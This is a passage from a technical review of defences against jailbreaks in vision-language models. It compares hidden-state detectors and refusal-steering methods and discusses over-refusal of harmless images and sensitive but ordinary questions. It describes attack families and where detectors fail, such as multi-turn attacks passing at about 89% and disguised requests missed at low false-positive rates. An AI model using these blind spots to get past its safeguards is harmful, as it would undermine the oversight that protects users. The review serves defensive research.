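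Precision tends to fall when a test contains more harmless inputs, so the drop overstates the change in the detector's accuracy. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless inputs, also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for MM-Vet, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so harmless questions about scans looked slightly more suspicious on average than attacks.

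The usual test doesn't reveal this problem because all its harmless inputs come from one source, MM-Vet. The researchers trained two simple detectors on MM-Vet alone and scored each new input by its distance from the MM-Vet examples. The AUROC was 0.994 with hidden states from LLaVA-1.6 and 0.977 with embeddings from FLAVA, a separate model that encodes images and text. Neither detector was trained on harmful examples, so recognising MM-Vet was almost enough to pass the test.

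### Comparing two distances

RCS uses harmful examples as well as harmless ones. The researchers first choose a layer of the VLM, using 100 pairs of nearly identical prompts, one harmless and one harmful. They score each layer by how well the hidden states at the last input position separate the two groups, combining three measures: the width of the gap a linear classifier can find, how tightly each group clusters, and the distance between the group averages relative to the spread within each group. The best layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6 and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL.

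Matched pairs reduce differences in topic and style, but here they are used only to choose the layer. Random prompts from Alpaca and AdvBench led to nearby layers (17, 19 and 20 in LLaVA), so the choice doesn't depend much on matching. The detector is trained on 1,000 harmless inputs from Alpaca, OpenAssistant and MM-Vet, and 1,000 harmful ones from AdvBench, JailBreakV-28K and a collection of text jailbreaks. Because the two classes come from different sources, the detector can still learn differences in wording instead of harmfulness, as other probes have.

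Next, a three-layer network reduces each hidden state to 256 numbers, from 4,096 in LLaVA. Training minimises the sum of two losses, with the second weighted about five times as heavily as the first. The first loss pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes inputs from different datasets apart, up to a fixed margin. The second separates the averages of the two classes:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\ m - \lVert \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}} \rVert\big)$$

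This loss is zero once the averages are at least $m$ apart.

RCS deliberately strengthens the information about the source dataset that Fomin had tried to remove from hidden states. The theory is that harmless requests form several groups instead of one. In one experiment on LLaVA, leaving out the dataset loss lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924, so the grouping helped. That result doesn't establish whether it also helps with harmless requests from a source unlike any of the three in training.

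The last step gives a new input its score. In the nearest-neighbour version, the software scales each projected vector $z$ to length 1 and calculates

$$s(z) = \lVert z - z^{\text{harmless}}_{(k)} \rVert - \lVert z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z^{\text{harmless}}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest harmless training example and $z^{\text{harmful}}_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest harmful one. A higher score means the input is relatively closer to the harmful examples.

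For example, suppose each vector has two numbers and a new request is at (0.6, 0.8). The harmless examples are at (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), which are 0.28 and 0.89 away. The harmful examples are at (0.28, 0.96) and (0, 1), which are 0.36 and 0.63 away. With $k = 2$, the score is 0.89 − 0.63 = 0.26, on the harmful side of zero. With $k = 1$, it would be 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, on the harmless side, because the nearest example happens to be harmless. RCS uses $k = 50$ so that a few unusual examples don't decide the result.

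The subtraction addresses JailDAM's problem. Suppose an X-ray question is at a distance of 1.2 from the harmless examples and 1.3 from the harmful ones. A detector that measures only the first distance would flag the question as unfamiliar. RCS subtracts the second distance from the first and gives a score of −0.1, because the question is slightly closer to the harmless examples.

The other version of RCS treats each training dataset as a cloud of points with its own centre and spread, and uses the Mahalanobis distance. With this measure, the same difference from the centre counts as a smaller distance in directions where the dataset varies more. The score is the distance to the nearest harmless cloud minus the distance to the nearest harmful one.

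The researchers justify both scores with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By this lemma, the test that detects the largest share of harmful inputs at a given false-positive rate ranks inputs by the ratio of their probability under the harmful distribution to their probability under the harmless one. The difference between the two distances approximates that ratio. But RCS estimates the harmful distribution from known attacks, so the lemma does not guarantee that the test is optimal for attacks from a different distribution.

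### Results on unfamiliar data

The researchers tested the detectors on 1,000 harmless and 900 harmful inputs from sources mostly absent from training. JailBreakV-28K contains three families of attack. They trained on two and tested on the third, a FigStep-style attack. The table compares the detectors, with averages over 20 training runs for RCS.

| Detector | Values it reads | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
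|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | FLAVA | 0.617 | 37.6% | 18.0% |
| JailDAM | CLIP | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with harmful examples added | CLIP | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| RCS, Mahalanobis | LLaVA-1.6, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| RCS, nearest neighbours | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 21 | 0.963 | 96.1% | 17.8% |
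| RCS, Mahalanobis | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

On LLaVA, RCS clearly outperforms HiddenDetect in the same test, but its results vary between runs. Its false-positive rate averages 10.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points across runs that differ only in their random seed. The researchers attribute this variation to training about a million weights on 2,000 examples.

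Only 150 of the 900 harmful inputs belong to the held-out family from JailBreakV-28K. Another 200 use optimised image noise, a kind of attack that is also new to this detector. The remaining 550 are plain harmful questions from XSTest and the text version of FigStep, which are new sources but not a new kind of attack. The figures in the table combine all the inputs, so a detector could do poorly on the held-out family and still score well overall.

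The text half of the test is fairly demanding because the harmless questions come from the same two collections as the harmful ones. The image half is easier because every harmless input with an image uses a VizWiz photograph, so a detector might separate harmless inputs from attacks by the style of the picture.

### Does the detector need the protected model?

The RCS paper argues that FLAVA's poor result proves that a detector needs the hidden states of the VLM it protects. The gap between 0.617 and 0.986 is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the two detectors differed in method as well as in the model their inputs came from. The FLAVA detector was a plain classifier, without RCS's projection or its comparison of distances.

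The CLIP results depend heavily on the method. JailDAM's AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915 when the researchers trained one autoencoder on harmless inputs and another on harmful ones, then subtracted one reconstruction error from the other. CLIP has no access to LLaVA's hidden states and was not trained to refuse. A detector can therefore achieve most of RCS's best improvement over chance without information specific to the protected model.

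The remaining 0.071 suggests that LLaVA's hidden states contain something useful that the CLIP vectors lack. This could be a judgement about harm that LLaVA acquired in safety training, or the backbone's better understanding of language. A researcher could tell these apart by running the whole RCS method on a language model of similar size that has had no safety training.

The performance of RCS also depends on which token positions it uses. On layer 16 of LLaVA, the nearest-neighbour version reached 0.977 at the last input position, 0.908 with the average of the last five tokens, and 0.727 with the average of all tokens. The researchers conclude that the signal is sharpest just before the model begins its answer. But averaging in hundreds of visual tokens would also dilute a signal about harm, so these results don't show that the signal concerns the decision to refuse. The researchers didn't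 include the last token of the instruction in the comparison, where text models represent harmfulness more separately from refusal.

### Attacks spread over several messages

RCS did badly on attacks that develop over a conversation, such as those in SafeMTData, where each message looks fairly innocent and the harmful aim emerges gradually. When the training data contained none of these conversations, accuracy on them was 11.2%.

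The subtraction that helps with medical images makes this failure more likely. A detector such as JailDAM flags whatever is unfamiliar, so it has some chance of catching a new attack. RCS flags an unfamiliar request only if it is relatively close to known attacks. A conversation that resembles ordinary ones at every step is closer to the harmless examples, so RCS lets it through.

Adding only five to ten SafeMTData conversations to the training data let RCS detect most of the 100 test conversations while remaining about as accurate on the original test. The researchers suggest that a few examples are enough to locate a new cluster because the projection compresses the relevant information into very few dimensions.

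That would be useful to a developer, who could collect ten examples soon after discovering an attack. But the new cluster may partly represent SafeMTData's multi-message format. The harmless inputs in the original test are single questions, so the test doesn't measure whether the updated detector also flags harmless conversations with several messages.

### Training without any jailbreaks

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, train a detector on harmless and openly harmful requests, but no jailbreaks. They first train a linear probe at every layer on 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, each with a matching generated picture. Each probe estimates the probability that a request is harmful, which gives a list of probabilities, one per layer. They then train an autoencoder to reproduce these lists for 320 harmless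 requests.

Suppose a model has three layers and a disguised request gives the probabilities (0.4, 0.6, 0.2). The autoencoder, which was trained only on lists from harmless requests, reconstructs this list as (0.1, 0.1, 0.2). The score is the squared error, 0.3² + 0.5² + 0² = 0.34. This is above the threshold for LLaVA-1.6, which was 0.253, so the detector would flag the request.

An unfamiliar topic should cause fewer false alarms here than in JailDAM, because the autoencoder receives estimates of harm instead of a description of the whole input. Liang and colleagues tested this with MMMU questions on art, computer science and mathematics. On LLaVA, the average scores for these subjects were between 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for MM-Vet questions and 0.48 to 0.90 for the attacks. None of these subjects is close to anything harmful, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms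 on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

Across six kinds of attack, the average AUROC was 0.982 for LLaVA, 0.984 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.971 for CogVLM. Replacing AdvBench with HarmBench as the source of harmful training requests barely changed the results. AUROCs were lowest on MML's disguised requests, at 0.880 to 0.965. In one case, the detector gave a harmless request for code to reproduce a chart a higher score than an MML attack.

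Liang and colleagues also tried training the autoencoder to reconstruct harmful requests badly, which raised the average slightly on two models and lowered it on the third. This is compatible with the RCS result because their probes had learned from harmful requests before the autoencoder was used. Both methods therefore depend on harmful examples, and neither supports the idea that modelling harmless data is enough.

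The safe test questions all came from a version of MM-Vet, while the attacks came from MM-SafetyBench and HADES. The high AUROCs may therefore be partly due to differences between the benchmarks, as JailDAM's were. Detectors like these will probably do worse against an attacker who designs inputs to evade them, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't anticipate such attacks in their tests.

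### Selecting neurons by their effect on refusal

RCS and the probes of Liang and colleagues select whatever separates the training classes. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, select the numbers to read by intervening on the model. They start with attacks that have already succeeded and search for neurons whose removal would make the model refuse. A "neuron" here is one number in a layer's output. At each layer, they learn a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron, multiply the layer's output by $1 - m$, and minimise

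$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + L_{\text{CE}}$$

The cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the model is likely to begin with "Sorry". The first term adds up the mask values, so it penalises removing more than necessary. With $\lambda = 0.1$, fewer than 2% of the neurons received a substantial mask value. Gan and colleagues call these neurons JailNeurons and train a linear classifier on their values at evenly spaced layers.

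Removing the JailNeurons in a single layer during 500 successful attacks raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 0.20 in Janus-Pro, and to between 0.26 and 0.46 in LLaVA. Removing five times as many random neurons left it at or below 0.005. The JailNeurons thus affect the model's behaviour, which has not been shown for the signals most detectors use. But random neurons are a weak control, because the search chose the JailNeurons for their effect on this word. The JailNeurons may suppress "Sorry" without representing anything about a jailbreak.

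The detector generalised well when its training data was varied. At a false-positive rate of at most 5%, the LLaVA detector trained on JailBreakV-28K caught 94.2% of attacks that used optimised image noise, a kind absent from its training data. The one trained only on FigStep caught 52.4% of them. The JailBreakV-28K detector also caught every FigStep attack, but its training data already included attacks of that type.

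The harmless training data mattered just as much. Gan and colleagues trained three detectors on the same attacks, each with a different set of harmless inputs. The table shows, for LLaVA, how often each detector flagged harmless inputs, including screenshots used to test AI agents (ScreenSpot and AndroidControl).

| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MMBench | Text-only prompts | ScreenSpot | AndroidControl |
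|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MMBench | 16.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text-only prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

No detector made errors on the kind of harmless input it was trained on. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and Gan and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on it learns to recognise the answer format. A detector trained on text-only prompts may learn that an image means an attack. Choosing neurons by their effect on refusal did not prevent this, because the final classifier still learns from harmful and harmless data that also differ in other ways.

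MM-Vet probably worked better because its questions are more varied. Even with MM-Vet, the detector had a higher false-positive rate on XSTest and OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, and it flagged some ordinary questions about the Second World War. Gan and colleagues regard these benchmarks as stress tests that don't reflect everyday use. But history and medicine are everyday subjects, and people asking about them would get most of the false alarms.

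### Running costs

None of these detectors adds much computation. LLaVA took 0.638 seconds to process the prompt. The nearest-neighbour version of RCS added 0.026 seconds, about 4%, and the Mahalanobis version added 0.036 seconds. Both used less than 0.015 gigabytes of extra memory.

Methods that examine the model's answers take far longer. JailGuard, for example, makes eight altered copies of a request and compares the answers, on the theory that a jailbreak won't work on every copy. Liang and colleagues found that it took 15 to 21 seconds per request, while their own detector took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds, including prompt processing. Training that detector took 14 seconds.

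A detector can save time by stopping an attack early. Gan and colleagues' detector stopped a FigStep request to LLaVA after 1.02 seconds, whereas a full answer took 12.08 seconds. The detector saves no time on harmless requests, so its effect on a service's total processing time depends on how much of the traffic is harmful.

### When harmful requests are rare

Researchers usually test detectors on about as many harmful inputs as harmless ones. In ordinary traffic the harmful share is much smaller, and that changes what a flag means. If a fraction $\pi$ of requests is harmful, and the detector catches a fraction $T$ of those and flags a fraction $F$ of the harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

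$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}$$

The nearest-neighbour version of RCS on LLaVA catches 94.1% of harmful inputs and flags 10.1% of harmless ones. If a service received a million requests and 1,000 were harmful, the detector would catch 941 of the harmful requests and also flag 100,899 of the harmless ones. Of the 101,840 flags, 0.9% would be correct.

A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms. The next table assumes, very optimistically, that the detector continues to catch 94.1% of harmful requests.

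| False-positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1% | 100,899 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 48.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90.4% |

For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be just under 0.1%, about a hundredth of the rate in the test. A service that refuses every flagged request needs a rate close to the one in the last row. A service that sends flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check could tolerate more false alarms, but at 10.1% it would have to run that check on about a tenth of its traffic.

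Because most real traffic is harmless, the RCS researchers propose setting the threshold for a false-positive rate below 1%. They expect the method to still catch most attacks at that threshold because its AUROC is close to 0.99, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. For example, if four of 100 harmless requests score higher than every attack and the other 96 score lower, the AUROC is 0.96. But a threshold that allows only one false alarm is then higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches no attacks.

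On MML attacks against LLaVA, Liang and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.965 but caught none of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same happened on Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. On another attack against LLaVA, its AUROC was 0.976 and it caught 22.3%. Across all six attacks, at the same false-positive rate, it caught an average of 48.7% on LLaVA, 76.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 71.7% on CogVLM. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 5% of its flags on LLaVA would be correct, and it would miss about half of the attacks.

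*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector for both jailbreaks and prompt injections, designed from the start for a low false-positive rate. At each of several layers, the detector finds the training examples nearest to the new input and calculates the share that are harmful. The score is the average of these shares. For example, if 8, 9 and 4 of the ten nearest examples are harmful at three layers, the score is 0.7. The method is simpler than RCS because it has no learned projection, but it uses far more training data, about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 harmful examples.

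Azov and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless inputs in a separate validation set. On the test set, the version for Phi-3.5-Vision flagged 0.5% of harmless text inputs, five times the intended rate. The nearest-neighbour version of RCS appears to have flagged 32%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a detector that flagged 0.5% of harmless requests would be right in only about one flag in six, even if it caught every attack.

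RCS still had the higher F1 score on Phi-3.5 across the whole test. But about 60% of the test inputs are harmful, and false alarms lower F1 very little when so few inputs are harmless. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how a detector would perform on ordinary traffic.

The Phi-3.5 detector reached an F1 of 0.99 on images, with no false alarms. But many of the visual attacks in this test are pictures of written text, while the harmless images come from benchmarks of ordinary visual questions, so the detector could be partly detecting the presence of text rather than harmful content.

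Thresholds also had to be set separately for each model. Azov and colleagues chose their settings on other models, then applied them to Gemma-4-E2B, using examples processed by that model. With the old threshold, the F1 score was 0.62 on text and 0.68 on images. Adjusting only the threshold raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.98. For SmolVLM2, none of the shared settings they tried met their false-alarm limit, so a developer can't assume that a detector will transfer to every model.

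Confirming a very low false-positive rate takes a large test. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless inputs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To establish a rate below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmless inputs without a false alarm, and those inputs would have to resemble the requests that users send.

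## Using a refusal direction learned from text on images and video

Steering changes a model's hidden states so that the model writes the refusal itself, whereas a detector can block an answer without changing anything inside the model. Steering also tests whether the model responds to the refusal signal. D'Incà and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from text prompts alone and applied it to images and videos in five recent VLMs. With their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.5% of unsafe images, up from 14.2%, and 2.2% of safe ones, up from 0.1%. Other models refused more safe images, and one lost about a quarter of its correct answers on a general test.

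### Strengthening a direction taken from text

D'Incà and colleagues started with 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions and kept only the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. They calculated the refusal direction at the last input position in every layer, then steered with this formula:

$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\hat{d}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The projection $h \cdot \hat{d}$ measures how far the state lies along the refusal direction. The formula pushes the state further towards refusal when the projection is positive and further away when it is negative.

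In the first test, D'Incà and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and InternVL3.5-8B to caption images from ViSU, a set of 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, while steering one layer at a time. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction partly carried over to images. But the models also refused many safe images, and Gemma refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10. Increasing $\alpha$ generally made the models refuse more images of both kinds and lowered their accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a stricter version of MMMU.

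The over-refusal came from the presence of an image, whatever it showed. In Gemma, the hidden states for safe and unsafe images both lay far along the refusal direction, apparently because any image in the prompt shifts the state that way. The formula then amplified this shift along with any response to harm.

Before steering, these models refused at most 0.5% of the safe images, although their hidden states already pointed towards refusal. A large projection onto the refusal direction is therefore not enough to make a model refuse. The hidden-state result seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' finding that images moved LLaVA's hidden states towards the safe side. They studied older models and measured the change from a caption to an image, so both results may be right.

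### Subtracting the effect of the image

MARS first estimates what any image adds to the hidden state. D'Incà and colleagues ran 128 randomly coloured images through the model and averaged the hidden states. They subtract this average, $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, from the state for a new prompt:

$$h_c = h - \mu_{\text{neu}}$$

The coloured images have no content that could be safe or unsafe, so this step needs no harmful pictures. Afterwards, Gemma's states for unsafe images were closer to its states for refused text, and its states for safe images were closer to those for accepted text.

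MARS then steers only if the centred state $h_c$ points towards refusal:

$$s = \max(0,\ h_c \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

The distance to the nearer of the two text averages, for accepted and refused prompts, limits the size of the step:

$$r = \min\big(\lVert h_c - \mu_{\text{acc}} \rVert,\ \lVert h_c - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert\big), \qquad \bar{h} = h + \frac{r}{\lVert s \rVert}\,s$$

(The full formula adds a small constant to $\lVert s \rVert$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The limit is meant to keep the new state among those that ordinary prompts produce, since a larger step might make the model write nonsense.

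Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average state for the coloured images is (6, 8). A harmless photograph gives (6, 7) and a harmful one gives (8, 9). Their projections are 9.2 and 12, so the first formula would push both towards refusal. Subtracting the average leaves (0, −1) and (2, 1), with projections of −0.8 and 2, so MARS steers only the harmful photograph.

Suppose the average accepted text prompt is at (0, −4) and the average refused one is at (6, 4). The harmful photograph's centred state is then 5.4 from the accepted average and 5 from the refused average. The step has length 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so it adds (3, 4) to the hidden state, moving it from (8, 9) to (11, 13).

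The projection determines whether an image gets a step but doesn't affect the step's length, because the formula divides $s$ by its own length. Even an image with a projection of 0.1 gets a step as long as the distance to its nearest text average. A harmless image that falls just on the wrong side of zero can therefore get a large step.

D'Incà and colleagues also use text to choose which layer to steer. They score each layer on three measures: how similar the refusal directions from two sets of prompts are, how many new prompts lie closer to the correct average, and how far harmless prompts lie on the safe side of the midpoint. They rescale the scores, add them and steer the layer with the highest total, which was layer 23 for Qwen3-VL.

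Some independent evidence supports this choice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that similar properties predicted how well steering worked in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that separation predicted it across several model families. Both results are correlations. In MARS, leaving out the second score changed the layer selected for Molmo2-8B, and the model's refusal rate on unsafe images fell from 68.1% to 12.3%.

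### Results on images

The table shows results before and after adding MARS. The refusal rates are for ViSU, where the models only had to write captions.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | 39.8% → 39.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
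| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

Many of the probes in earlier experiments could have learned that harmful pictures were darker or contained lettering. The MARS direction comes from text, so it can't have picked up such patterns from an image dataset. It could still respond to subjects that harmful text and unsafe pictures share, such as violence, rather than to harm. Testing it on harmless pictures of alarming subjects, such as surgery, would help show which it responds to.

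Re-centring was essential for some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images and 97.1% of unsafe ones, and InternVL refused 63.9% of safe ones. Qwen3-VL without re-centring refused 14.8% of safe images and 97.9% of unsafe ones, and re-centring also removed some of its correct refusals. Re-centring with eight coloured images worked almost as well as with 128.

Steering only the inputs that point towards refusal made little difference to refusal rates. When D'Incà and colleagues removed this condition, Gemma refused 43.7% of unsafe images instead of 43.3%. This small change makes sense because, without the condition, inputs with a negative projection are steered away from refusal, so harmless requests still go unrefused. The unnecessary steering slightly lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro, for example from 36.5% to 34.6% for InternVL.

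MARS lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on MMMU, and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro, although D'Incà and colleagues conclude that MARS preserves usefulness and describe Qwen3.5 as showing "modest over-refusal". MARS changes nothing when the projection is negative, so it must have steered at least an eighth of MMMU's harmless questions. Yet the refusal rate on safe images was only 0.6%. The results may differ because exam questions are unlike requests for captions, or because steering made some answers wrong without turning them into refusals.

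AdaSteer, an earlier steering method for text models, may suit Qwen3.5 better than MARS. In the same tests, it left MMMU accuracy at 52.0% and raised refusals on MM-SafetyBench from 45.2% to 80.0%, compared with 76.9% for MARS. But it hardly increased refusals of unsafe images on ViSU.

### Counting apologies

D'Incà and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it matched one of 15 set phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". On HADES, they also used Llama Guard, a text-only safety classifier, to judge whether the answers were safe. They replaced the openly harmful wording in HADES with a neutral question about the activity shown. This change alone lowered Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 94.7% to 62.0% and InternVL's from 76.6% to 16.7%.

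| Model | Refused | Judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 17.9% → 59.2% | 37.4% → 82.1% |
| Molmo2-8B | 17.2% → 95.8% | 41.0% → 97.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 16.7% → 88.3% | 62.6% → 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% → 98.3% | 92.0% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.3% → 99.5% | 91.2% → 99.8% |

For InternVL, refusals rose by 71.6 percentage points but safe answers rose by only 17.2, so many of the answers that MARS turned into refusals had already been harmless. After steering, at least 8.5% of InternVL's answers were judged unsafe despite containing a refusal phrase. Some may have apologised and then complied. Others may be errors by Llama Guard, which received the original harmful request instead of the picture.

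### From still images to video

Video-SafetyBench pairs unsafe videos with requests that sound harmless. MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on it from 28.8% to 88.2%, Qwen3.5's from 26.2% to 78.2% and Molmo2's from 28.8% to 69.2%. InternVL's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%, so it still answered almost nine requests in ten, though D'Incà and colleagues point out that this 2.5-fold increase is in line with the other models.

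They don't report how often the models refused harmless videos, which is a serious omission. They attribute the over-refusal of images to the fact that any image moves the hidden state towards refusal, whatever it shows. A video could do the same, and MARS may not remove the whole effect because the average it subtracts comes from still images. The results show that the text direction can make these models refuse videos, but not that it distinguishes dangerous videos from safe ones.

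### Copying a later layer into an earlier one

*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (SASA) also changes hidden states, but uses a trained classifier to decide whether to refuse. Wang and colleagues argue that early layers largely determine whether a VLM refuses, before the middle layers have extracted the request's meaning. To find the layers that matter for refusal, they looked for the attention heads whose removal most changed the final hidden states for harmful requests, and found most of them in early layers. Removing five of these heads raised the attack success rate on requests that the models had refused by 59 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 for MiniGPT-v2.

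This doesn't establish that the decision happens early, because removing an early head may damage information that later layers need in order to produce a refusal.

SASA replaces each token's state in an earlier layer, $h_s$, with its projection onto the same token's state in a later layer, $h_f$:

$$h_s' = \frac{h_s \cdot h_f}{h_f \cdot h_f}\,h_f$$

If the earlier state is (4, 2) and the later one is (1, 1), the new state is 6/2 × (1, 1), or (3, 3), which points in the same direction as the later one. In LLaVA, the method copies from layer 15 to layer 13, and the model continues from layer 13. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of harm from the first token's logits, and the method blocks the answer if that probability exceeds 0.5.

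Copying raised the classifier's accuracy on VLGuard from 59.2% to 94.4% for LLaVA and from 82.1% to 90.6% for Qwen-VL. Qwen-VL's false alarms on MM-Vet also fell from 22% to 5%. It is less clear whether the middle layers' understanding caused the improvement, because copying from layer 7 of Qwen-VL to layer 5 gave almost the same accuracy on VLGuard as copying from layer 18 to layer 17. However, copying from layer 7 to layer 5 caused false alarms on 31% of MM-Vet.

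D'Incà and colleagues retested SASA on their five models. It made Gemma refuse 71.1% of ViSU's safe images, and on Qwen3-VL it detected only 20.1% of the unsafe ones. With SASA, every model refused more than 98% of the time on MM-SafetyBench, but SASA's classifier had been trained on jailbreak data. SASA also did better than MARS on video for three of the four models tested, though D'Incà and colleagues again give no figure for harmless videos. As with other detectors, a classifier trained on particular attacks seems to work better against similar attacks and less predictably on other inputs.

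### Steering in proportion to the risk

MARS steers at full strength or not at all. *Risk-adaptive Activation Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2025) instead adjusts the strength to an estimate of how risky the request is. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tests a later version of this risk-adaptive method.

Park and colleagues first asked LLaVA-1.5-7B how to make the object in a picture, using pictures of ordinary objects and weapons. The hidden states at the last input position hardly differed between the two groups. Adding a safety instruction didn't help, but adding a short written description of the picture did, especially when the picture stayed in the prompt. They attribute the failure to LLaVA paying too little attention to the dangerous object. This supports the view that LLaVA often fails to recognise harm that only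 a picture conveys.

Their defence therefore has the model describe the picture, adds the description and a safety instruction to the request, and generates the first three tokens of an answer. It compares the model's probabilities for these tokens with those for an average refusal. The similarity $S$ gives a risk score $\rho$ between 0 and 1, where $S_b$ is the average similarity on 100 calibration examples and $a$ is a constant. The software then returns to the original request and steers the first three tokens of the real answer:

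$$\rho = \sigma\big(a(S - S_b)\big), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \rho\,(\mu - h)$$

$\mu$ is the average last-layer hidden state at the same point in a refusal, calculated from 50 harmful text requests. If $h$ is (2, 6) and $\mu$ is (8, 2), a risk of 0.5 gives (5, 4), and a risk of 1 gives (8, 2).

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method reduced the attack success rate from 59.3% to 2.8% on FigStep and from 47.2% to 7.6% on SPA-VL, while the model's MM-Vet score stayed at 30.5. The rewritten prompt without steering reduced the attack success rates about as much, to 2.8% and 7.1%, but the MM-Vet score fell to 28.6. Steering lets the model answer harmless requests from the original prompt, without the safety instruction that makes it too cautious.

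When the risk is 1, the formula replaces the original hidden state with the average refusal state. This happens in the last layer, so the only step left is the conversion to logits. The method in effect writes the first three tokens of a standard apology, much as Zhao, Xu and colleagues inserted a prepared opening. It may be a good defence, but we can learn little from its success about whether the model's earlier layers use a refusal signal.

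### Refusing harmless questions

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, used steering to make VLMs refuse questions unrelated to harm, which they call configurable refusal. For example, a developer might want a biology tutor that declines to discuss other subjects.

LLaVA rarely refuses such questions even when the system prompt tells it to, so there are few refusals to calculate a direction from. Yang and colleagues supplied the refusal by appending an apology to each forbidden question. They ran the result through the model, subtracted the average hidden state for the question alone, and used the difference as the steering vector. They then trained a small separate model, on 200 permitted and 200 forbidden questions, to change the VLM's hidden states in this way for forbidden questions and leave them unchanged for permitted ones.

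When biology was the permitted subject, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 0.5% of the biology questions and 95.0% of the others. The training penalised the small model for changing both kinds of question in the same direction. Without that penalty, LLaVA refused 97.0% of the biology questions too.

### What steering shows about the model

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so *Line of Sight* (2025) also tests VLMs by steering. It adds a direction to the visual tokens and checks whether the model describes a different object. If changing a hidden state along a direction changes the answer, the later layers must respond to that change. MARS passes this test for refusal, at least for the models and inputs on which refusals rose. This is stronger evidence that later layers respond to the direction than a high AUROC, which could be just as high if they all ignored it.

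MARS has no reported comparison with random directions of the same length. This control would make the result more convincing, because a large enough push in almost any direction might disturb a model's answers. Wei and colleagues made such a comparison when they removed the jailbreak-related shift, and the random change had almost no effect. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) also compares its direction with random ones and with directions calculated from shuffled labels. A random push would probably not produce fluent apologies, so running the control on MARS is unlikely to overturn the main result, but it would show how much of the effect is specific to the direction.

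Steering a model along a direction can make it refuse, but this doesn't show that the model uses that direction without steering. In MARS, a formula outside the model checks the projection and decides whether to steer. The results show that the projection helps identify unsafe images and that steering causes refusals, but not that the model itself connects the two. Without steering, Qwen3-VL refused only 14.2% of the unsafe images. A researcher could test whether the model normally uses the direction by removing it when the model processes images it would otherwise refuse. If the refusals disappeared, the model would have depended on the direction. Arditi and colleagues did this with text-only models, but D'Incà and colleagues only strengthened the direction.

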